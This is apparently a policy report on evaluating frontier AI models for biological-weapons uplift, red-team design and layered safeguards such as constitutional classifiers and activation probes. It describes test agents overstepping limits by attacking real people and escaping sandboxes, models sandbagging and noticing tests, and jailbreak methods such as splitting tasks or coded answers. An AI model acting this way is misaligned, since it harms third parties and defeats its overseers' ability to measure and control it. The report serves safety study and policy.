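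A more reliable method would be to run a short set of tests on every update and begin a full review if the scores rise noticeably. Some changes deserve a review even if the scores stay the same. If the developer connects Dogwood to laboratory equipment, lets customers retrain it or loosens its safeguards, users may be able to do things they could not do before.

For repairs, a sensible rule would let developers tighten a safeguard at once and test it afterward. When Anthropic added a safeguard against the reported jailbreak in Fable 5 in June 2026, keeping the weaker version in use for a 30-day review would have helped nobody.

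### What the testers are told to look for

Two red teams that attack the same model for ten days each can find different dangers because their instructions differ. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this effect in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, in which instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words and time limits from 30 minutes to two weeks.

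The experiment used the instructions from five real exercises, one of them AISI's, each rewritten for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 sets. An AI model then used each set to attack each of five open-weight models 100 times. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions contained worked examples and 14.4 percent when they did not. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1 percent) than when they did not (18.7 percent). A typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as switching to a different target model, which shifted them by about 1.31.

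On the best-guarded of the five models, attacks succeeded 13.9 percent of the time when the assigned target was physical harm in general, but only about 5 percent of the time when it was something more specific. A review of Dogwood for biological weapons would probably name specific weapons, so it might produce a reassuringly low success rate. But the higher figure does not prove that broad instructions uncover more serious dangers, because an attacker with a broad assignment can settle for something mild, and the study counted mild and severe successes alike.

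The study is also limited because no human red-teamers took part and a single AI model judged every answer. The worked examples and definitions came with the original instructions, so other differences between the texts may explain part of the effect. The main patterns reappeared when the researchers used a frontier model as the attacker and as the target, but people may react to instructions more or less strongly than AI models do.

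In any case, the institute could easily fix this by giving its red teams several sets of instructions, some broad and some narrow, and describing them in its report. Feffer and colleagues argue that a success rate means little to a reader who does not know what the attackers were asked to do.

### Who would do the testing

In its 2024 *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, advised the American government that outside testers should have enough access, independence, expertise and resources. No available tester is strong on all four.

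| Tester | Independence | Expertise | Security clearance | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weak, since it profits from the release | Knows the model best | Limited | Most people and computers |
| Paid contractor | Limited, since the developer chooses and pays it | Strong in particular fields | Varies by firm | Small specialist teams |
| Registered auditor | Better, if a regulator can take away its license | Mostly still to be built | Possible | Few firms so far |
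| Government institute | Independent of the developer, though not of the government | Good if it can hire | Easiest to arrange | About 100 at AISI; CAISI has far less money |

Developers still do much of the testing themselves, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026. At a meeting in December, the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies will choose their own auditors.

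Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines OpenAI's proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, as under the American AI Security Act. Khan therefore expects the rule to be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. The proposal also relies on private auditors for yearly checks. Khan points out that an auditing profession would have to be built from scratch, and that with only about five frontier developers, a government body might do the checks faster and more independently.

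That argument is convincing for biological weapons, where the tester may need classified information and a company's launch should not depend on a firm it pays. But Khan warns that usable clearances and arrangements for sharing secret information with model testers do not yet exist. OpenAI's proposal would also have CAISI develop its methods with the companies it evaluates, which would reduce the independence that makes a government tester attractive.

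### The British and American institutes at work

AISI tests models, often with many of their restrictions removed, and passes its findings to the developers, but it does not approve or ban models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. Its staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and it has £360 million in government funding. AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026.

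AISI's access depends on goodwill, however. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving AISI access first. Later that month, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed a report that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it has not lost all early access. But a British law that made release depend on AISI's tests would have to deal with a US government that wants to test models first.

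CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. In April the center lost a new director within days of his appointment. His successor resigned after a few months, and the center had no permanent leader in November.

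Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that administration officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments, though it continued testing. More recently, officials asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring the center more money and influence. Both may be right, but the public would have trouble telling because it no longer sees the assessments.

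The federal framework for voluntary testing is no easier to inspect. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September 2026 that it was still unpublished, and it does not appear to have been published since. Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose results or even that a review took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive", but outsiders cannot tell what Astra had to do or how well it did.

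Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the tests concern hacking. If the framework covers nothing else, a model could complete the federal review without anyone checking whether it helps with biological weapons.

### When the test itself does harm

A model without safeguards is dangerous, particularly when it works as an agent, carrying out a long task on its own with tools such as a web browser. AISI had been giving such agents access to the open internet in some cyber tests, because real attackers have it. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of 122 runs of one hacking challenge, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations.

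Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that almost all of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the person in charge, who refused to accept it. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations.

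AISI had resumed most of its work by October 1. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes it made before resuming: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments.

Private testers had similar trouble. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had reached real systems from outside companies' test environments, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep models with reduced cyber safeguards off the internet by default and to monitor them throughout, Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*. Federal agencies published similar voluntary advice on October 16. It recommends letting agents reach only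 approved addresses and restarting work only when senior leaders accept the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

These precautions make the tests safer but less realistic. A criminal would have internet access, so testing an agent without it may understate what the agent could do for a criminal. Testers can partly compensate by copying useful material into the isolated system, which again takes preparation before day 1.

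AISI's pause lasted about two months, twice as long as Dogwood's entire review. If an incident like this stopped the tests on day 10, the deadline would pass before they were finished, and the developer could release a model that had just attacked strangers on the internet. A law could prevent this by extending the deadline by the length of any security pause. The developer would then have to wait even if the institute had caused the incident by setting up its test badly.

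## Dangerous capability: when a model could help someone make a biological weapon

Dogwood failed its capability evaluation because it gave novices substantial help with dangerous biology. To establish that a model gives such help, testers have to compare how well people do a task with the model to how well similar people do it with other means, such as the internet alone. Researchers call the improvement "uplift".

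### Uplift, knowledge and risk

A claim about uplift is incomplete unless it specifies who is using the model, for what task, and what they would use otherwise. "This model helps with virology" could mean that it saves a professor an afternoon, or that a history student can now do something that used to take years of training. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. People can do worse with a model than without one if they trust its mistakes.

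Knowledge alone does not amount to uplift. Even a model that has learned every microbiology textbook may add little except speed, because anyone can read the same books in a library. A high exam score does not establish uplift either, because exams test how well the model answers clear questions written by experts, while an amateur whose experiment has just failed may not know what to ask.

Risk depends on uplift, but also on how many people want to build a weapon, whether they can get the materials, whether safeguards stop them and whether the police notice. Suppose a model called Elm raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous procedure from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, and a trained biologist's from 20 percent to 30 percent. The novice's chance grows tenfold and the biologist's by half, but if 100 novices and ten biologists tried, Elm would add about one success in each group.

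### Novices, biologists and states

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete novices do. A novice needs help with nearly everything, including judging whether the answers are any good, while a trained biologist can spot a bad answer and may be stuck on only one or two unfamiliar steps. A state weapons program already has laboratories, money and specialists, so a model matters to it mainly if the model can help design something new or replace an expert the state cannot hire.

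Most published trials recruit novices. This makes sense if the main worry is that AI will greatly increase the number of people who could make a weapon, but these trials provide little evidence about people with more expertise. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

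State programs are the hardest to study because nobody can randomly assign weapons programs to work with or without a model. Developers instead give teams of experts a model and a difficult research problem, then ask other experts to judge the result.

### Testing the model without a user

Question sets are the cheapest and least realistic tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 percent on its private biology questions. Models first passed that level in 2024, and by late 2025 the best scored up to about 61 percent, which is 60 percent higher than the expert score. The expert baseline in chemistry was 48 percent, and models were quickly catching up to it.

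These scores can show that a model lacks the knowledge to be of much use, in which case the inquiry could end early. Frontier models have long had that knowledge, and a regulator could not work out from a rise from 61 to 70 percent how many more people could carry out a dangerous procedure.

In a harder test, the model writes a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a piece of laboratory work. AISI uses AI graders to score each protocol from 1 to 10 against a rubric. A protocol that scores below 5 lacks at least one essential component and could not work. AISI also had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check the scores. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024, and they take seconds to write one that would take an expert several hours.

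People can fail at an experiment even with a correct protocol, so troubleshooting tests ask what to do when an experiment goes wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the leading model scored 43.8 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialized questions about practical laboratory problems, while virologists answering within their own fields scored 22.1 percent. On AISI's troubleshooting questions, the best systems scored almost 90 percent higher than experts, whose score in biology was 44 percent. The institute also tests models on questions with photographs, such as a picture of a dish that may be contaminated, and models overtook experts on some of these in mid-2025.

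Troubleshooting scores are probably the most worrying results from tests of this sort, because a beginner without a supervisor lacks practical advice. But the person who wrote the question has already noticed the problem and chosen the relevant details. A beginner may describe the wrong symptom or not realize that anything has gone wrong.

Design tasks give the model tools and let it work as an agent. One of AISI's tasks concerns plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. Models learned to find the necessary sequences in online databases even when the instructions did not name them, but as of late 2025 they still failed to design a plasmid from start to finish. The institute nevertheless thought AI help might shorten the work from weeks to days. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, published in September 2026, reports that agents have since beaten the median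 expert at designing DNA fragments, automating laboratory work and evading the screening of DNA orders.

An agent that succeeds at such a task has produced a computer file. The user no longer needs to understand the design, which can remove a real obstacle, but someone still has to physically make what was designed.

### Novices at a computer

None of these tests includes a person using the model for help. AISI ran a study that did, in which it asked non-experts to write protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

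When a model multiplies the odds of success by 4.7, the change in the chance of success depends on the internet group's success rate. If 20 percent of that group had succeeded, about 54 percent of the group with a model would have. If only 2 percent had succeeded, about 9 percent of the group with a model would have. Both would be substantial uplift, but in the second case more than nine in ten novices with a model would still fail.

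*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger set of tasks. Ten people without a scientific background spent two months answering questions from several biology tests, alternating between using AI models and only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, each received longer design or coding tasks to do with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks and could compare answers from several leading models of mid-2025.

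With models, novices' adjusted accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, making it roughly three and a half times as high. The paper's summary describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, a phrase others have repeated, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 percent with models and 5.1 percent without, while experts scored 22.2 percent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison favors the novices.

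On one long virology task, people who used the models did no better than people who didn't, scoring 53 percent against 58 percent. Everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues think this meant participants mainly had to read rather than search for information, which suggests that much of the uplift elsewhere came from finding the right information quickly.

The study has weaknesses that could matter for a release decision. Ten people produced the results on six of the eight test sets, some participants had experience testing AI models, and a few found test questions online. But the gap was so large and appeared on so many tests that these weaknesses probably do not explain it.

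Amazon researchers and outside specialists got a different result with a harder task. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 140 worked on biology. One group used an unreleased frontier model, another used a search engine, and a third wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

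The researchers decided in advance that the model's effect would count as material only if it was statistically significant, changed a score by at least a tenth of its range, and appeared both when people started from nothing and when they revised an existing plan. The effect met this standard only for radiological weapons, and Amazon added protections against such misuse and retested the model before releasing it more widely. The model had no material effect in biology, although the experts rated its instruction as equal to an expert's in 19 percent of cases.

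That is reassuring about biology, but under the rule, a model that greatly helped beginners starting from nothing could still pass if it did little for people who already had a plan. The study also relied on experts' guesses about whether a plan would work, because nobody could ethically carry one out.

### Novices in a laboratory

A laboratory trial replaces some of those guesses with physical results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public one in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone through five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had leading models from Anthropic, Google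 and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

Participants had access to a well-equipped laboratory but received no protocol, and no instruction beyond safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI. They had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used a model.

The main measure was whether a person completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6 percent). The researchers had expected the group with models to do better. It did slightly worse, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

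Some of the other results favored the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of people succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among those who attended nearly every session. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the model made success less likely, to 2.62.

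The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people in either group completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete them. With the actual numbers, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is evidence against the idea that in mid-2025 an ordinary beginner with a chatbot could do the laboratory work of a trained virologist, but it cannot show that the models were useless.

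Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and novices had trouble spotting these errors. Over the eight weeks, people who used the models lost some confidence in them, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

AISI reports more worrying results from its own laboratory studies, in which novices could succeed at hard tasks with a model's help. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, whereas Hong and colleagues found no such link. But AISI published little detail about these studies, and heavy use may result from doing well, since people who get further have more to ask about. The finding is a good reason to run another large trial, but not yet to set aside the Boston result.

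### How the results fit together

| Trial | Who counted as a novice | What they had to produce | Result in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Non-experts | A written protocol | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible one |
| Zhang and colleagues | People with little or no experience of complex experiments | Answers, designs and code | Accuracy up from about 5 to over 17 percent |
| Gupta and colleagues | People with at least one relevant college course but no finished degree | A plan for a whole attack | No material uplift |
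| Hong and colleagues | People with at most two weeks of hands-on experience | Physical results in a laboratory | 5.2 percent with models, 6.6 percent without |

The trials measured different things, so one model could produce all four results. Suppose 10 percent of novices can write a workable protocol with the internet alone. At 4.7 times the odds, about 34 percent could write one with Elm. Suppose also that only one in 20 people with a workable protocol can carry it out by hand, and that Elm does not improve manual skill. Elm would then raise the share of novices who complete both steps from 0.5 percent to 1.7 percent.

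This more than triples the number of people who succeed, which would matter a great deal if many people tried. But in a trial with 76 people in each group, the expected result would be zero or one success without Elm and one or two with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A large uplift on paper is therefore compatible with a laboratory trial that detects no effect, even if both are accurate.

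The same reasoning suggests that the uplift on paper would carry over into physical results if models became better at teaching manual skills, for instance by watching a user's hands through a camera, or if users could send their designs to an automated laboratory. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that a frontier model could do.

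The gap between Gupta and AISI is harder to explain, because volunteers in both studies produced written work. AISI's volunteers wrote one protocol, while Amazon's had to plan everything from buying materials to avoiding the police. A model can help with one stage without improving the whole plan. The studies also used different models and standards of success, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

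Developers' own reports have similar problems. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the nonprofit research organization GovAI in October 2026, finds that biological evaluations are difficult to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. It recommends a standard format for reporting uplift. It also finds that evaluations focus on the public version of a model and cover trusted access less consistently, in which vetted users get capabilities that are closed to everyone else. Those users are often trained biologists, so a trial with novices does not measure how much the model would help them.

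### Where developers draw the line

Most large developers turn this evidence into decisions by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which they require stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models* summarizes the company's policy as saying that a model reaches CB-1, the threshold for weapons that already exist, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

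The CB-2 threshold concerns new weapons and more capable users. Anthropic has changed its wording, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The earlier version covered models that could assist expert-backed teams with moderate resources. To meet the later version, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold looks higher. A model that doubled an expert team's speed might have met the old threshold, but it would probably not meet the new one if the team still needed its best specialist.

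OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a level called High, which resembles CB-1. A model reaches it if it can meaningfully help people with basic relevant training create known biological or chemical threats. A higher level, Critical, includes helping experts create new and highly dangerous threats, among other things. OpenAI first treated a product as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. It said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

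Anthropic's recent models all fall between its two thresholds. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model in September 2026, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Mythos 5.1 and retained several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying. Anthropic also released the smaller Sonnet 5.5 "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities".

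In June 2026 Anthropic said it was much less clear that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 than it had been for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In November it again decided that a new model, Mythos 5.2, fell short of CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the evidence from the system card. Teams of experts spent up to 16 hours on research problems with the model, and other experts graded their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

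Doing fifteen days of work in about two is a large gain in speed, so the decision rests mainly on the low feasibility scores and the poor judgment. thezvi agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic has not said clearly what score would have crossed the threshold. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that Anthropic's determination depends mostly on exercises with human participants in which models failed to show strategic judgment or expert-level ideas. Such exercises are slow and hard to repeat, and their outcome depends on who takes part. Automated tests would be easier to check, though the earlier sections of such an evaluation show why a high automated score proves less.

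Thezvi's complaint is the more serious one for a release condition. A company can reasonably use its judgment in protecting its own product, but a regulator that refused permission because a model seemed too capable, without first defining "too capable", would face the same objection that companies made to the export controls of June 2026.

### When a test cannot rule out a capability

Testers often cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the Boston trial shows why. If a developer had set its threshold at a doubling of novices' success on a typical task, the trial would not settle whether the models had reached it, because the pooled estimate is 1.42 but the range extends to 2.62. The same data would be fairly good evidence that the models were below a threshold set at a tripling.

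When tests can't settle whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, developers usually treat it as if it has. According to a summary of its *System card*, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help described by its threshold at the time, so it applied the stronger safeguards tied to that threshold. Developers accept the expense of a possibly unnecessary safeguard, and the annoyance to some legitimate users, because a missing one could contribute to an epidemic.

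For CB-2, Anthropic relies more on evidence of what a model cannot do. It concludes from particular weaknesses that the models fall short of CB-2. This reasoning is sound as long as the weaknesses are really the model's own and would hinder an attacker as much as they hindered the test teams.

A law would have to say whether the regulator or the developer bears the burden of proof. If a regulator may refuse release only when a test demonstrates dangerous uplift, an inconclusive trial helps the developer, which then has little reason to pay for a better one. If the developer must show that dangerous uplift is unlikely, an inconclusive trial hurts it, so it has good reason to recruit more volunteers. But even the Boston trial, with 153 people over eight weeks, was inconclusive, so under the second rule many developers would have to assume that their models provide dangerous uplift and rely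 on their safeguards.

### How a test can miss a capability

All of these decisions assume that testing brought out what the model can do. Evaluators call this elicitation, and it is often done badly. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outscored novices who were using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 percent alone, while people with models scored 25 percent. About 90 percent of participants gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, so refusals do not seem to have been the main obstacle. The users were failing to get the best out of the tools. In Boston, 40 percent of those with models never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, although judging cells by eye was part of the work.

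A trial with clumsy novices fairly represents today's typical user, but an attacker may practice for months, and the public is getting better at using AI every year. A careful review would therefore measure both the average participant and the best ones, and compare them with the model working alone.

Testers can also get better results from a model by refining its instructions and tools. AISI spent two weeks doing this for one model on a set of hacking tasks, and the model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The refined setup reached a 25 percent success rate with about 13 percent of the computing budget that the original setup needed. The gain may not be the same in biology, but two weeks is half of Dogwood's whole review, and an attacker would have no deadline.

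Missing tools cause a similar error. A model that invents a DNA sequence from memory may be able to look up the correct one if it has access to a database. Hong and colleagues note that systems built for biology had reduced such mistakes since their trial. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, teams in the expert exercise with Mythos 5.2 had significant operational problems that came from particular products and tools, not necessarily from the model. Some of the low scores that kept the model below CB-2 may therefore come from problems that a software update could fix. Testers can reduce this risk by giving the model every tool customers will have and testing again when better tools appear.

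A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behavior outside tests harder to predict. It says it also relies on monitoring during training, records of the models' use inside the company, external testing and research into the models' internal workings. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

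Test awareness makes a capability evaluation unreliable only if the model responds by holding back. Students, by comparison, usually try harder when they know they are being tested. Awareness is a more direct problem for evaluations of how a model chooses to behave.

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. AISI has confirmed that models can do this when told to, including models several generations behind the frontier. They can do worse on dangerous tasks while performing normally on harmless ones, and sometimes do so subtly enough to fool automated monitors. As of its December 2025 report, AISI had not detected a model sandbagging during a test without being told to.

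AISI had some success detecting sandbagging with monitors that read a model's answers and written reasoning, and with probes that look for signs of deception in its internal activity. The probes worked well on small models at every level of difficulty, while the monitors became less accurate as tasks got harder. Both did worse on a larger model carrying out a complex task with tools, partly because an honest mistake and a deliberate one can look the same. Sandbagging was also harder to detect in models that researchers had trained to imitate weaker ones than in models merely told to fail.

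For biology, testers could pair each dangerous task with a harmless one that needs the same skills, then look more closely at any model that did well on the harmless task but badly on the dangerous one. The pairs would be difficult to match exactly, and the comparison would miss a model that underperformed on both tasks. But that model would also seem less capable than it did in its developer's other tests, which is another reason for the developer to hand over its own results with the model.

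## Safeguards: what stands between a user and a dangerous answer

A developer that cannot show that its model is harmless has to rely on safeguards. Suppose a hosted model, Fir, could give a novice real help with a biological weapon, and a user with no laboratory training asks it for step-by-step instructions for producing a dangerous virus. The developer has several chances to stop the answer, beginning long before the user asks.

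### What Fir never learned

A developer can remove dangerous material from a language model's training text before training begins. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried this at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to find and remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the rest. On a test of harmful knowledge, filtering cut a model's margin over random guessing by about a third. The models' useful abilities stayed intact.

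If the filter worked well, Fir may give only a vague or mistaken answer, and clever wording cannot extract facts the model doesn't have. But most of the margin remained in this experiment. A filtered model can also read a scientific paper that the user pastes into the conversation, or find one itself if it has a search tool.

Filtering the training data adds nothing to the cost of each answer, but mistakes are hard to correct. A developer that discovers a gap in the filter after training must retrain the model or depend on the other safeguards. If the filter removes too much, the model becomes less useful to people who study dangerous viruses to make vaccines.

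### What Fir learned to refuse

After the main training, developers train a model further on examples of requests it should decline. This also adds almost no computation while the model is in use, because no separate program has to run. It works fairly well on blunt requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian user who built malware with Claude. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller tasks across several sessions.

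Refusal training protects much less against people who are trying to defeat it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested several versions of a Claude model on a sample of prompts from a red-teaming program. A version without refusal training gave a usefully detailed harmful answer about 16 percent of the time, and refusal training lowered this only to about 14 percent. Adding a classifier on the input cut the rate to 2 percent, and classifiers on both input and output cut it to 0.5 percent.

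The first figure is low, probably because many attackers had altered their questions so much that even an unguarded model no longer gave a harmful answer. The attackers also wrote these prompts to get past a model with refusal training, so the comparison understates how well that training works against ordinary users.

### How written rules become a classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language that describe permitted and forbidden content. In the version for chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden. The developer turns the rules into training data in several steps:

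1. A model without refusal training writes questions covering all the permitted and forbidden categories, then writes harmless and harmful answers to them.
2. Another model discards any refusals that slipped in.
3. The developer translates and paraphrases the examples and combines them with known kinds of jailbreak, so that the classifier learns to recognize the same content in disguise.
4. A model invents further attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
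5. The developer adds a large pool of ordinary harmless text and trains a language model to tell the dangerous examples from the rest.

If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new training examples without waiting for real attacks. The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones, because a classifier trained on few harmless chemistry questions may block all chemistry questions.

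Fir's user first meets the input classifier, which reads the request before Fir answers. If the request passes, the output classifier reads the answer while Fir is writing it. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful:

p(y = 1 | t₁, t₂, …, tₖ)

Here t₁ to tₖ are the tokens so far, and y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as the estimate passes a threshold. The user may already have read a harmless introduction, but should not get the instructions.

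The developer trains the classifier to reduce the sum of its errors at every token, and adds a smaller task, predicting the next token, to keep training stable. The system cannot take back words the user has read, so one score above the threshold is enough to end an answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore shift the training from the score at each token to the highest score so far. They do this gradually because using the highest score from the start could make training unstable.

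The output classifier also depends on the software around it. During human testing, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

### The price of the first version

Sharma and colleagues tested two main systems, and their best-known results do not all come from the same one. Human red-teamers spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but that prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it.

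The second system, which covered only chemical weapons, was far more practical. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and the model needed 23.7 percent more computing to run. In an automated test it blocked 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for a model with only refusal training. But human red-teamers attacked only the prototype, so the results do not show that a single system combined a low refusal rate with resistance to human attackers.

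The refusal figure is also less precise than it looks, because an increase of 0.38 points across 5,000 conversations is about 19 additional refusals. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions, so a chemist would notice the classifier far more often than the average user.

### Judging the question and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor and two general ways around the older design. An attacker could scatter fragments of a request through a long, harmless text so that the input classifier missed it. An attacker could also get the model to answer in disguised language, which the output classifier could not interpret without the question.

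Their solution is an exchange classifier. It checks the request alone, then reads the answer in batches as the model writes it, together with the conversation so far. A coded answer may look harmless by itself, but the classifier is more likely to recognize it beside the message that set up the code. Scattered fragments also become easier to spot once the model starts putting them together.

Red-teamers found serious weaknesses in this system less than half as often per attempt as in the older pair of classifiers. But a larger model now had to read every answer, so the new system needed about 50 percent more computing power.

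### A cheap first stage

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes compute. Cunningham and colleagues first ran a smaller classifier, which used about a third as much compute and passed roughly 10 percent of traffic to the larger one. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

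If the larger classifier uses one unit of compute per conversation, the two stages together use about 1/3 + 1/10, or 0.43 units. The first stage uses 77 percent of that because it reads everything. To save much more, the researchers needed a first stage that used less compute, and they found one inside the model they were protecting.

While Fir processes a conversation, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

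p = σ(w · a + b)

In this formula, a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fir computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

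A simple probe reacts too easily to single words, so the researchers average its scores over 16 tokens during training. They also changed how training penalizes errors. Two conversations can begin with the same harmless paragraph even if only one later turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe to score that paragraph at about 0.5, halfway between harmless and dangerous. The revised method barely penalizes a low score on the opening, but heavily penalizes a high score in a conversation that stays harmless.

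Probes and separate classifiers tend to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than combining two classifiers. In the final system, a probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier. The system then bases its decision on a weighted score, with 55 percent from the probe and 45 percent from the classifier.

| System | Computing cost of the safeguard (older system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
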